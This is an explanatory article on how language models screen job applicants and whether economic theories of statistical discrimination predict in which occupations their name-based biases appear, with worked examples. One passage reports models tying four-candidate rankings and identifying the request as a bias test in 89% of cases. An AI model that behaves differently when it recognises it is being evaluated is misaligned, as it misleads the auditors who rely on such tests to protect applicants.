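# Does statistical discrimination theory predict where language models are biased in hiring?

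## How do language models screen job applicants, and how is bias in their ratings measured?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, and they can also screen job applications. Researchers test these screeners for bias by submitting the same CV under different names and comparing the answers. They usually report an average gap between women and men, or between ethnic groups, which can hide differences between occupations. Lippens (2023), in *Computer says 'no'*, had ChatGPT rate fictitious applicants in 23 occupations and found no significant difference between women and men overall. For site-manager jobs, however, men averaged 66.79 points out of 100 and women with the same CVs averaged 64.58. If the average gap across all occupations is zero, women must have scored higher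 than men in some of the others.

Lippens interpreted his results as a sign of statistical discrimination. Economists use this term for treating individuals differently based on beliefs about their group when information about the individuals is missing.

Some employers already use AI in recruitment. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed more than 1,700 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% reported AI tools in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in HR. These figures cover all kinds of AI, and recruiting includes tasks other than screening, such as scheduling interviews. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms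 discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### From CV to score

A program sends the model the text of a vacancy and a CV with an instruction, and the model returns an answer in the specified format. Lippens asked for a rating from 1 to 100 of how likely the applicant was to get an interview. Gao and colleagues asked whether the applicant should go forward to a phone screen and allowed only "yes" or "no". In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave each model one vacancy and two profiles and asked which person to call back.

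The response format affects what bias an experimenter can detect. Models use numerical scores coarsely. ChatGPT gave exactly 70 in 42% of Lippens's cases and exactly 50 in another 25%, so an average gap of two points can arise because a few women drop from 70 to 50 while most lose nothing. A yes-or-no decision reveals bias only among applicants close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the outcome. In comparisons, the order in which applicants are listed can also affect the result, so Bone and colleagues ran every comparison twenty times, ten with each applicant listed first. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five recent models assess applications through ratings, yes-or-no decisions and four-person rankings. In the rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's position by an average of 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any they found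 for race.

A model's answers also depend partly on chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable words. At temperature zero it picks the most probable word, so the same input gives nearly the same answer each time. At higher temperatures the experimenter has to repeat the request and average the answers.

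Developers train these models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of websites, books and other writing, and it can pick up associations between names, groups and occupations in that text. The pre-trained model continues documents well but carries out requests poorly. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developer intends, typically using examples of good answers and judgements about which of several answers is better. Employers use the resulting instruction-tuned model.

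Pre-trained and instruction-tuned language models screen applicants very differently. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested both kinds across 177 American occupations. Qualifications and demographics together explained almost none of the variation in the pre-trained models' hiring decisions. For the instruction-tuned models, the pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit on which 0 means no explanatory power, was 0.29, and every qualification carried three to six times as much weight as in the pre-trained models. A bias in an instruction-tuned model may therefore come from either pre-training or post-training, and post-training may weaken, reverse or enlarge a bias learned in pre-training.

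### Changing only the name

The standard test for hiring bias is the correspondence audit, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a cue to group identity, usually the name. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous with a 2004 study in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs. CVs with distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

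Ordinary hiring records cannot establish this sort of thing. If an employer invites fewer women, the women who applied may have had less experience, or may have applied for more competitive posts. The audit removes such explanations because the researcher decides which name goes on which CV. Write Y(man) for the score that a given CV receives under a man's name and Y(woman) for its score under a woman's name. The causal effect of the name on that CV is

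Y(man) − Y(woman).

Researchers can rarely observe how a human recruiter responds to the same CV under two different identities, because receiving two identical applications would reveal the experiment. Field experimenters therefore vary the CVs slightly and average the results over many employers. A language model that receives each application in a separate request doesn't see the others, so Lippens could send 18 versions of the same application for every vacancy, one for each combination of nine ethnic identities and two genders.

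Separate requests also avoid a problem with side-by-side tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four candidates with otherwise identical CVs, the models returned a tie every time, whether the candidates differed in race or in a hobby. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. A tie under those conditions is weak evidence of how the same model would score the four applications in separate requests.

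The audit identifies only the effect of a name. Attributing that effect to ethnicity requires a further assumption, called excludability, that the name changes the answer only through the ethnic origin it is supposed to signal. Martiniello and Verhaeghe (2022), in *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?*, tested this assumption on 990 people of Belgian origin in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, using 180 names, and found evidence against it. Respondents placed 29.3% of Belgian names in the higher social class, but only 10.5% of Moroccan names. They thought 39.1% of the Belgian names and 17.7% of the Moroccan names belonged to highly educated people, and they were about four times as likely to see a Moroccan name as religious. These results call for some caution because around 40% of the answers were "don't know" and the questions may have prompted stereotypes that a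 recruiter skimming a CV would never think of.

The same respondents could nearly always tell that a foreign name was not Belgian, but they named the right country for only about a third of the Moroccan and Turkish names and a ninth of the Congolese ones. They also got the gender of Turkish names right only 62.5% of the time. Lippens drew several of his sets of names from this study, so a gap between Dutch names and all the others is easier to interpret than a ranking of minorities against each other, at least if models read names as these people did. Models may recognize names better than the respondents did. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for hiring and other decisions, showed 30 American names to four models, and all four assigned the intended race every time. Two of the models also rated the Black names as the least familiar, so even when models recognize race perfectly, its effect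 is hard to separate from the effects of other traits, such as familiarity.

A recruiter may infer from a foreign name that the applicant needs a work permit or speaks the local language badly. Every CV in Lippens's study gave Belgian nationality and the same language skills. A model that marks down an applicant with a Turkish name for weak Dutch therefore contradicts the CV. Statistical discrimination theory is about beliefs, so a test of it should look for this kind of inference. The role of social class is harder to determine, because a Belgian name with working-class associations might draw the same penalty. The penalty would then reflect a belief about class and have little to do with ethnicity.

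Researchers have also tried other cues. Wang and colleagues stated each applicant's gender, race and disability outright, which leaves no doubt about the group but resembles few real applications. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) instead added pronouns, memberships and gendered descriptions, so that a woman might be "empathetic" where a man was "decisive". The models it tested estimated higher salaries for the male versions. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of that gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Adding more cues makes an application more realistic but makes it harder to tell which cue affected the rating.

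### Three ways to express a gap

Suppose a model scores 100 CVs twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and every score is either 50 or 70. Under the men's names, 80 CVs score 70 and 20 CVs score 50. Under the women's names, 70 CVs score 70 and 30 CVs score 50.

The **rating gap** is the difference in mean score between two groups with identical CVs. The men average 66 and the women 64, so the gap is 2 points.

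The **callback gap** is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two groups invited to the next stage. If an employer invites everyone who scores at least 60, and 80% of men and 70% of women do, the gap is 10 points.

The **discrimination ratio** divides one group's positive-response rate by the other's, and a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. Here it is 70/80, or 0.875, so women receive 12.5% fewer invitations than men.

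With the same scores, a different cut-off would change the callback gap and ratio. An employer who invites everyone with at least 50 points invites all 200 applicants, so the callback gap is zero and the ratio is 1, while the rating gap is still 2. A small rating gap can therefore lead to a considerable difference in callbacks or none at all, depending on the cut-off.

The same gap in percentage points can also give different ratios between two groups' callback rates, so comparing people with models on percentage points alone can mislead. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, as Gao and colleagues summarise it, the callback rate for Black names was 6.5%, about 3.2 points below the rate for white names, a ratio of roughly 0.67. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test accepted 56% of applicants. If the favoured group's rate were 56%, a 3.2-point gap would give a ratio of 0.94.

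A callback gap also doesn't measure how many decisions the name changed. Gao and colleagues gave the 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of applications. In 953 pairs only the White name got a yes, and in 443 only the Black name did. The difference of 510 pairs is the reported callback gap of 2.12 percentage points. In the remaining 94% of pairs, both names got the same answer.

### Gaps that cancel out

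None of these measures, taken over a whole set of vacancies, can show whether bias sits in particular jobs. For that one has to compare the gaps themselves. The following scores are invented, with equal numbers of applications in each cell:

| Mean score | Site manager | Receptionist | Both jobs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Men | 67 | 63 | 65 |
| Women | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Gap (men minus women) | +2 | −2 | 0 |

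An auditor who looked only at the last column would pass this model as even-handed, although the name matters in both jobs. The **interaction effect** is the amount by which a group gap changes from one kind of job to another, here 2 − (−2) = 4 points. Researchers usually estimate it with a regression of the form

score = a + b × woman + c × site manager + d × (woman × site manager),

where "woman" and "site manager" equal 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. The table gives a = 63, b = 2, c = 4 and d = −4. The last coefficient is the interaction, with a minus sign because it describes what happens to women's scores relative to men's on moving from the receptionist's job to the site manager's.

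The average gap of zero in the corner of the table depends on the mix of vacancies. With three site-manager posts for every receptionist post, the same model would show an average gap of 1 point against women, and with the proportions reversed, 1 point against men. Two correctly conducted audits of the same model could therefore find average bias in opposite directions if they used different mixes of vacancies.

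Differences in bias between jobs (interactions) are also harder to establish than average bias. With equal numbers of applications for each group in each job, the difference between two jobs' gaps has twice the standard error of the average gap, so estimating it with the same precision takes about four times as many applications. A claim that bias is concentrated in certain jobs needs a test of this difference, because a gap can be significant in one job and insignificant in another even when the two gaps are too close to tell apart.

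Economists have two main explanations for why a recruiter would treat matched applicants differently. In taste-based discrimination, the recruiter dislikes a group, regardless of how productive he or she believes its members are. In statistical discrimination, the recruiter may not dislike the group but uses a belief about it to judge what the CV doesn't show. Both are unequal treatment, even if the belief is accurate.

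Beliefs about who is suited to a job can vary between jobs, and so can how much a CV reveals. Statistical discrimination theory should therefore help predict where gaps between groups appear and which group they hurt. Economists developed the theory to describe employers, who have money at stake and some experience of the people they hire. Does it also predict in which jobs a language model will be biased?

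## How does statistical discrimination work?

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, compared an employer to a traveller in a strange town deciding whether to eat at the hotel. The traveller can't easily find out how good the restaurants are, but believes that hotel food is usually worse, so makes it a rule to eat out. The hotel would sometimes have served the better meal, but the rule still makes sense if checking every restaurant takes more effort than it is worth.

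In the same way, an employer who believes women are on average less suited to a job may judge applicants by their sex if learning more about each person is expensive. Such a belief might come from experience with earlier employees, or only from a widespread view that women or Black people grow up disadvantaged.

### How much a CV changes the estimate

Let q be an applicant's true productivity, on a scale of 0 to 100. The employer can't observe q and sees only a signal y. For Phelps this was a test score, but a CV works in the same way:

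y = q + noise.

The noise is everything that makes a CV look better or worse than the person it describes, such as a generous reference or a bad layout. It averages zero and is independent of q. Both q and the noise are normally distributed.

An employer who took y at face value would make predictable mistakes. Take a group whose average productivity is 70, and an applicant from it whose CV suggests 90. A few members of the group really are that good, but many more are at 80 or so, and some of those have flattering CVs. The average productivity of everyone with such a CV is therefore below 90. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, wrote the best estimate as a weighted average:

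E[q | y, g] = (1 − r)·μ_g + r·y.

The left-hand side means the expected productivity of an applicant from group g with signal y. The **group prior**, μ_g, is the productivity the employer expects from group membership alone, before reading the CV. The weight r is the **signal reliability**, a number from 0 to 1 that determines how far the estimate follows the CV:

r = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(noise)).

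Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. The weight r is the slope of the best straight line for predicting q from y, which equals the covariance of q and y divided by the variance of y. Because the noise is unrelated to q, the covariance is Var(q), and the variance of y is Var(q) + Var(noise). The line passes through the group's average, where q and y both equal μ_g. So the estimate is μ_g + r·(y − μ_g), which rearranges into the weighted average above.

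Suppose productivity within each group has a variance of 100, so that most people are within 10 points of their group's average. If the noise also has a variance of 100, r is 0.5. If the noise variance falls to about 11, r rises to 0.9. Now take two applicants with the same CV signal of 72, one from a group with a prior of 70 and one from a group with a prior of 66:

| Estimated productivity (CV signal 72) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
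|---|---:|---:|
| Group prior 70 | 71 | 71.8 |
| Group prior 66 | 69 | 71.4 |
| Gap | 2 | 0.4 |

The two CVs are equally good, and yet the estimates differ, because the employer pulls each one towards a different average. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives the size of the gap:

gap = (1 − r) × (difference in priors).

The gap is the full 4 points when r is 0, because the CV then contains no useful information, and it shrinks to zero when r is 1, because group membership then adds nothing to the CV. The gap does not depend on the signal y, so an applicant with a brilliant CV loses as many points as one with a poor CV. Phelps drew this as two parallel lines, with the line for Black applicants below the line for White applicants.

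The gap in estimates affects decisions near the cutoff. If an employer invites everyone with an estimate of at least 70, applicants from the group with the higher prior need a signal of 70. Applicants from the other group need 74 when r = 0.5 and about 70.4 when r = 0.9.

Aigner and Cain didn't consider this behaviour economic discrimination, a term they reserved for cases where groups' average pay is out of proportion to their average productivity. If the priors of 70 and 66 are correct, an employer who pays according to the formula pays each group what it produces on average. But two people of equal ability still get different treatment. If both have a true productivity of 72, their CV signals will also average 72, and at r = 0.5 the employer will on average estimate one at 71 and the other at 69. Aigner and Cain found this inequality "profoundly disturbing", even though it didn't meet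 their definition, and Phelps ended his article by writing that discrimination "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical." A correspondence audit would count the different estimates for equal CVs as discrimination.

### When CVs are more reliable for one group

An employer can also have the same prior about both groups but trust their CVs to different degrees. A recruiter may know what a degree from a local university is worth but not how to judge one from abroad. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, mention language barriers between employers and minorities as another possible reason.

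Let both groups have a prior of 70, with r = 0.8 for the majority and r = 0.5 for the minority. A CV signal of 80 gives a majority applicant an estimate of 78 and a minority applicant 75. The employer discounts the minority applicant's good CV more heavily. A signal of 60, however, gives the majority applicant 62 and the minority applicant 65, because the employer also discounts the bad CV more heavily. In general the gap is

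(0.8 − 0.5) × (y − 70),

so it is zero for an average CV, grows as CVs get better, and changes sign for weak ones.

The direction of discrimination depends on which group's CVs are more informative. Phelps first considered employers who think that ability varies more among Black applicants. These employers find a very high score more believable from a Black applicant than from a White one, so they give the Black applicant the higher estimate. He then added the possibility that the test measures Black applicants' ability with more error, which reverses the result. Aigner and Cain thought it was more realistic to assume that tests are less reliable for Black applicants, and cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, predicted college grades less well for Black students than for White ones.

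Unequal reliability alone can't explain why one group earns less on average. The average signal in both groups is 70, so the average estimate is also 70, and the minority's gains on weak CVs offset its losses on strong ones. Economists have therefore looked for something else that would turn unequal reliability into an average disadvantage.

One possibility is selective hiring. If an employer invites only applicants with an estimate of at least 76, a majority applicant needs a signal of 77.5 and a minority applicant needs 82. The minority's advantage at low signals doesn't help, because the employer invites nobody with a low signal. With a cutoff of 64, the required signals would be 62.5 for the majority and 58 for the minority, so a lenient employer would favour the minority. Aigner and Cain described a version of this argument, and Fang and Moro report a later model by Bradford Cornell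 and Ivo Welch in which applicants compete for a limited number of jobs. As the number of applicants per job grows in that model, the probability that the majority fills every position approaches one, even though the two groups are equally able.

Aigner and Cain's main proposal was that employers dislike risk. An employer may care about more than the expected productivity of a new employee, because a bad appointment can cost more than an unexpectedly good one brings in. They showed that, under a standard way of describing dislike of risk, such an employer ranks applicants by

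estimate − k × remaining uncertainty,

where k measures how much the employer dislikes risk. The remaining uncertainty is the variance of q once the employer has read the CV, and it equals Var(q) × (1 − r). With Var(q) at 100, it is 20 for the majority and 50 for the minority. If k is 0.05, the employer takes 1 point off every majority applicant and 2.5 points off every minority applicant:

| CV signal | Majority, after risk discount | Minority, after risk discount | Gap |
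|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 61 | 62.5 | −1.5 |
| 70 | 69 | 67.5 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 77 | 72.5 | 4.5 |

The minority now does 1.5 points worse on average, although the employer believes the groups are equally productive. Weak minority CVs still have an advantage, but only at signals below 65, rather than below 70 as before.

Aigner and Cain doubted that this effect could be large. They argued that big firms can absorb the occasional bad appointment, and that the employers least worried about risk should bid for the undervalued workers and raise their pay. If the discount were large, somebody would also profit from designing a better test for the group whose test results are hard to interpret. Black workers at the time earned perhaps 10 to 30% less than White workers with the same schooling, a gap they thought far too large to be explained by employers' caution. They also knew of no data in which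 minority workers with weak qualifications earned more than comparable White workers, as the model implies. They concluded that statistical theories probably explained little of the discrimination in labour markets, at least under the usual assumptions about competition.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

So far the groups have differed before the employer meets them, either in average productivity or in how well their CVs reveal it. Discrimination can also cause such differences. Fang and Moro describe a model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz in which workers decide how much to invest in their own skills. When an employer pays workers according to its estimate of their productivity, one extra point of productivity raises a worker's expected pay by only r points. A majority worker with r = 0.8 keeps 80% of the return, and a minority worker with r = 0.5 keeps 50%. The minority therefore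 invests less and becomes less productive on average, although the groups were equally productive before.

Kenneth Arrow showed that statistical discrimination can arise even without the difference in reliability. His conference paper *The Theory of Discrimination* (1971, published in a book in 1973) describes firms with skilled and unskilled jobs. In Fang and Moro's account of the model, the cost of acquiring the skill varies from worker to worker but has the same distribution in both groups. A firm sees a worker's race for free but has to pay for a test to find out whether the worker has the skill.

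The firm has to recover the cost of testing from the skilled workers it finds. If 80% of a group are skilled, it needs 1.25 tests on average to find one, and if 40% are skilled, it needs 2.5. Firms therefore offer skilled workers lower wages if they come from a group in which firms expect few workers to be skilled. The lower wage makes the skill less worth acquiring, so fewer members of the group acquire it, and the firms' expectation comes true.

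Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, turned this into a theory of who gets the better jobs. Paying two people different wages for the same work is illegal and fairly easy to detect, so they assumed equal pay within each job. In their model, employers can still require stronger evidence from one group before giving its members the better-paid jobs.

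A simplified version with invented numbers shows how two identical groups can end up in different positions. Workers first decide whether to train for a better job. Training costs between 0 and 100, spread evenly across the workers in each group, and getting the better job is worth 100 to anyone. Employers can't see who has trained. They see the result of an interview, which can be good, unclear or bad:

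- A trained worker has a 40% chance of a good interview and a 60% chance of an unclear one.
- An untrained worker has a 20% chance of an unclear interview and an 80% chance of a bad one.

An employer gains 1 by giving the job to a trained worker and loses 3 by giving it to an untrained one, so it is worth giving someone the job only if the chance that they have trained is at least 75%. A good or bad interview reveals whether the worker has trained, but after an unclear one the employer has to rely on a belief about the worker's group.

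| | Employers believe 80% of the group have trained | Employers believe 40% of the group have trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that a worker with an unclear interview has trained | 92% | 67% |
| Do employers appoint that worker? | Yes | No |
| A trained worker's chance of the job | 100% | 40% |
| An untrained worker's chance of the job | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training to a worker | 80 | 40 |
| Share of workers who find training worthwhile | 80% | 40% |

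In each column, the employers' belief at the top turns out to be correct. Workers who expect to be hired after an unclear interview have good reason to train, and 80% of them do. Workers who expect to be turned away have less reason to train, and only 40% do. Economists call each outcome an equilibrium because nobody can do better by acting differently while everyone else carries on as before. Employers can therefore correctly believe that 80% of one group and 40% of another are trained, even though the two groups began with the same abilities and the same costs of training.

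Part of the harm falls on people who did train, since a trained member of the second group gets the job 40% of the time, while an equally skilled member of the first always gets it. Employers also lose, because they gain 0.68 for each worker they interview from the first group but only 0.16 for each from the second. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, calls Arrow's version of statistical discrimination an inefficient outcome caused by a coordination failure. This contradicts the common idea that statistical discrimination must be efficient because employers use all their information.

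One employer can't fix this alone. If it started hiring workers from the second group after unclear interviews, it would lose an average of a third of a unit on each, because only two thirds of those workers have trained. Its change also wouldn't lead more workers to train, because workers in Coate and Loury's model don't know in advance which employer they will meet. All the employers would have to change together, or the government would have to intervene, and even that might not work. If employers meet a quota by lowering their standard for the second group, its members may have less reason to train, and Coate and Loury showed that the stereotype can survive or even get worse.

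Employers correctly see that fewer members of the second group are qualified, and may wrongly conclude that the group is less capable by nature. In the model, the difference exists only because employers expect it.

The example doesn't determine which group gets the 40% belief. Onuchic makes the broader point that the economic theories explain how employers can come to treat groups differently but do little to predict which groups suffer. This is a serious problem for prediction, because a researcher who can choose the priors after seeing the results can fit any pattern of bias. A penalty against either gender could be explained by a low prior for that gender. To test the theory, the researcher has to get the priors from another source, for instance by asking people what they believe about each group in each job.

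### Accurate beliefs, mistaken beliefs and dislike

In Arrow's model, employers' beliefs about each group are correct. Phelps's formula also applies when those beliefs are wrong, because it uses the employer's prior belief about the group's average, not the true average. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) calls statistical discrimination accurate if the employer's beliefs about productivity and about the reliability of the signal are correct for each group, and inaccurate otherwise.

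Aigner and Cain refused to base their theory of discrimination on employers' mistakes. An employer who wrongly thought White workers more productive would overpay them, and they expected competitors with better judgement to take over the business. They found mistakes even less convincing than prejudice as an explanation, because a prejudiced employer at least gets some satisfaction from paying White workers more.

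Aigner and Cain's objection depends on employers finding out when they are wrong, and often they don't. An employer who rejects an applicant never sees how well that person would have worked. Bohren and colleagues also cite psychological research on how stereotypes exaggerate real differences. For example, Florida has a higher proportion of old people than the rest of the United States, and somebody may conclude that most Floridians are old. More experience doesn't necessarily correct such mistakes, because people may use the same mistaken view of the world to interpret what they see. The objection is strongest where employers hire many people from both groups, measure their performance and face strong competition.

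Mistaken beliefs create a problem for anyone trying to work out why an employer discriminates. Bohren and colleagues illustrate it with two groups, M and F, whose average productivity is 5 and 4.5 on an arbitrary scale. The signal has a reliability of 0.8 for both. A researcher finds that the employer hires applicants from group M if their signal is at least 6.25, but requires 6.75 from group F. Group M's bar is what one would expect from an employer who correctly believes that the group averages 5 and wants an estimated productivity of at least 6, since 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 6.25 = 6. At least three different employers would set the higher bar for group F:

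| Employer | Average productivity the employer expects from group F | Estimate the employer requires from group F | Signal that group F needs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistaken, no dislike of group F | 3 | 6 | 6.75 |
| Accurate, some dislike of group F | 4.5 | 6.3 | 6.75 |
| Sees no difference, stronger dislike of group F | 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 |

The mistaken employer holds both groups to the same standard but badly underrates group F. The other two hold group F to a higher standard than group M, as an employer who disliked hiring from group F would. All three make the same decision about every applicant, and so would many employers with intermediate combinations of belief and dislike. A correspondence audit records only decisions, so it can show that discrimination exists without showing its cause. Likewise, a gap between two names in Lippens's ratings from ChatGPT doesn't by itself reveal a belief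 about productivity.

Researchers have often tried to solve the problem by comparing an employer's decisions with the two groups' actual productivity. Suppose the researcher learns that group F's true average is 4.5. An employer with accurate beliefs and no dislike of group F would have hired its members if their signal was at least 6.375. The employer's actual bar is higher, so accurate statistical discrimination can't be the whole explanation. Many researchers would attribute the rest to dislike, which assumes that the employer knows the true average. They would therefore wrongly conclude that the mistaken employer in the table, who believes the average is 3, dislikes group F.

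A bar of exactly 6.375 would have been no more conclusive, because the employer might have had accurate beliefs and no dislike, or might have underrated group F and deliberately favoured it to compensate. Outcome data can therefore rule out purely accurate statistical discrimination, but can't distinguish mistaken beliefs from dislike.

Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination that ten economics journals published between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 49 tested whether the cause was prejudice or beliefs, and only 7 tested whether the beliefs were wrong. Some of the discrimination that economists have attributed to prejudice could therefore come from mistaken beliefs.

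They also ran a hiring experiment to show how much this can matter. Some participants acted as workers and answered a set of questions. Others acted as employers, who saw profiles of 20 workers and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. The employers knew they would earn more if the worker they hired had answered more questions correctly. The profiles gave the worker's country, gender and age, along with details such as favourite drinks and films, but nothing about how well the worker had done. In the formula, r was close to zero, so the employers had little to base their wage offers on except their priors.

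The employers offered lower wages to Americans than to Indians, and lower wages to women than to men. The Americans had done slightly better than the Indians, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The women had done worse than the men, and that gap was much larger than the gap in wage offers. An economist who assumed the employers' beliefs were accurate would have concluded that the employers disliked both Americans and men, even though they offered men more than women.

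But when asked what they believed, the employers wrongly predicted that Americans would do much worse than Indians, and predicted that women would do only slightly worse than men. These mistakes accounted for most of the apparent prejudice against Americans and a large part of the gender gap in wage offers. Bohren and colleagues then told the employers how each group had performed and asked for offers to ten more workers. The employers moved their offers toward what the facts supported, which they would have had less reason to do if their stated beliefs had been a cover for dislike. Researchers can also distinguish beliefs from dislike by varying how much evaluators know about each applicant, since better information should weaken the effect of a prior belief but not that of a dislike.

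## In which jobs does the theory predict the largest gaps?

Phelps's formula treats productivity as a single number, but jobs require different skills. A site manager has to understand construction and keep subcontractors to a schedule, while someone who sells clothes has to get on with customers. An employer may expect a group to be good at one of these skills and bad at the other.

Let w_jk be the weight of skill k in job j. The weights in each job add up to 1, and an applicant's productivity in the job is the weighted average of his or her skills. If the CV gives a separate signal about each skill, the employer can estimate the skills one by one with the formula for a single job. The gap between groups A and B with identical CVs is then

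gap_j = Σ_k w_jk × (1 − r_k) × (μ_Ak − μ_Bk).

The symbol Σ_k means a sum over all the skills. The reliability r_k measures how well the CV reveals skill k, and for now it is the same for both groups. The gaps should therefore be largest in jobs that depend heavily on skills that a CV reveals poorly and on which the employer expects the groups to differ.

### Gender in gender-atypical roles

Suppose an employer expects men to average 70 at technical work and women 62, but expects women to average 70 at dealing with customers and men 64. The reliability is 0.5 for both skills.

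| | Site manager | Clothing seller |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weight of technical work | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weight of dealing with customers | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Points from technical work | +3.2 | +0.4 |
| Points from dealing with customers | −0.6 | −2.7 |
| Gap (men minus women) | +2.6 | −2.3 |

The employer favours men as site managers and women as clothing sellers, with an interaction effect of 4.9 points. The preference reverses only because the employer expects women to be better at one of the skills. An employer who expected men to be better at every skill would favour men in both jobs, though perhaps by different amounts, because no skill can have a negative weight. The theory therefore predicts bias against each gender in the other's jobs only if the employer's priors favour men on some skills and women on others, and Phelps's formula does not supply those priors.

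The employer needs to know how productive the women who apply are, given a CV that matches the vacancy. The share of women in an occupation is weak evidence of that, so it is a poor source for the priors. Few site managers are women, for example, but that is little reason to expect a woman with a matching CV to be worse at the job.

Take equal numbers of men and women, with ability at site management spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. Every man with an ability above 60 applies. That is 40% of men, and they average 80. Only 10% of women apply, so women make up a fifth of the applicants. The average ability of these women depends on why there are so few of them:

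| Why few women apply | Which women apply | Their average ability | Gap at r = 0.5 (men minus women) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| They expect a hostile workplace, and only the best think it worth the trouble | Those above 90 | 95 | −7.5 |
| Few are interested, whatever their ability | A quarter of those above 60 | 80 | 0 |
| The best have better offers elsewhere | Those between 60 and 70 | 65 | +7.5 |

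The last column is approximate because these abilities are not normally distributed. The female share is 20% in every row, but an employer with accurate beliefs would favour women in one row, men in another, and neither in the third. Self-selection can even outweigh a real difference in ability in the population. If women's ability ranged only from 0 to 90 and those above 80 applied, they would average 85, which is 5 points more than the men who apply.

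Real occupations probably mix these cases. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) points out that workers' choices contribute to occupational segregation, as well as employers'. It cites research suggesting that women more often avoid well-paid jobs with long hours, which would lower the female share without making the women who do apply any less able. Past discrimination would also lower the share, and if employers demanded more of women than of men, the women they hired would tend to be better than their male colleagues. An employer who marks women down as site managers only because few site managers are women is therefore making a mistake, as is anyone who draws the same conclusion from a large body of text in which most site managers are men.

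The female share of a job could still matter by affecting how accurately recruiters judge each gender. In *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, Baek and Makhdoumi model a firm that judges applicants more precisely when it has recently hired from their group. A recruiter who has rarely hired a female site manager might then find women's CVs hard to judge, and one who has rarely hired a man to sell clothes might have the same trouble with men's. With a high cutoff, each gender would be at a disadvantage where it is rare, even if the recruiter believed both equally able, so this version of the theory doesn't need opposite priors. However, it implies that a weak CV would do better under a woman's name than a man's in a male-dominated job, and that lenient employers would favour whichever gender is rarer.

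### Ethnicity in favourable jobs

Lippens found ethnic bias mainly in full-time jobs, day shifts and jobs with high language requirements, and connected this to statistical discrimination in two ways. Recruiters want to avoid a costly wrong hire, so they are more inclined to offer ethnic minorities poorer conditions, and they rely on signals associated with a group, such as language skills. Both arguments leave out some steps. Employers with more applicants may also set a higher cutoff for better jobs, which could produce a similar pattern in callbacks.

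Hiring mistakes can explain a larger gap in favourable jobs only if minority CVs are less reliable, employers dislike the resulting uncertainty, and a bad appointment does more harm in those jobs. If both groups' CVs are equally reliable and the priors are equal, a cautious employer marks everyone down by the same amount. Under these three conditions, the average gap in Aigner and Cain's model is proportional to k, the employer's dislike of risk. With the numbers used earlier, the gap is 0.6 points in a job where k is 0.02 and 3 points in a job where k is 0.1.

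Employers can behave this way without disliking risk. *Diversity in the Workplace* (Morgan and Várdy, 2006) models an employer who interviews candidates one at a time and has to pay to dismiss any hire who can't do the job. Majority and minority candidates are equally likely to be competent, but the employer finds minority candidates harder to read. The more a dismissal costs, the surer the employer wants to be before hiring. In the paper's example, half of all candidates can do the job. Because interviews with minority candidates reveal little, they rarely move the employer's estimate far from 50%. An employer who requires 95% certainty will therefore hardly ever hire a minority candidate, while one who requires only 5% will hire almost all of them.

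In this example, suppose competence is either 1 or 0, and the interview noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for majority candidates and 1 for minority candidates. An employer who requires 95% certainty that a candidate is competent hires about 16% of the majority candidates interviewed and 0.4% of the minority candidates. If the employer requires only 5% certainty, the figures are 84% and 99.6%. Morgan and Várdy therefore predict that minorities will be most underrepresented in jobs that demand rare skills, and overrepresented in jobs that nearly anyone can do. They also mention that when members of Congress asked US Supreme Court justices why they had so few minority clerks, the justices replied that they could not take a chance on even one clerk who might not be a top performer.

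Braun and colleagues suggest why minority applicants might be especially hard to judge in better jobs. They assume that recruiters assess credentials equally well for everyone but form less precise impressions of minority applicants. Recruiters rely more on impressions for analytical and interpersonal work, while credentials are more informative for routine work. Their "discretion index" is B/(B + P), where B is the noise in the recruiter's impressions and P is the precision of the objective evidence. The extra noise in the overall assessment of a minority applicant is proportional to B times the square of this index. If a management job has B = 3 and P = 1, and a clerical job has B = 1 and P = 3, the extra noise is 27 times as large in the management job.

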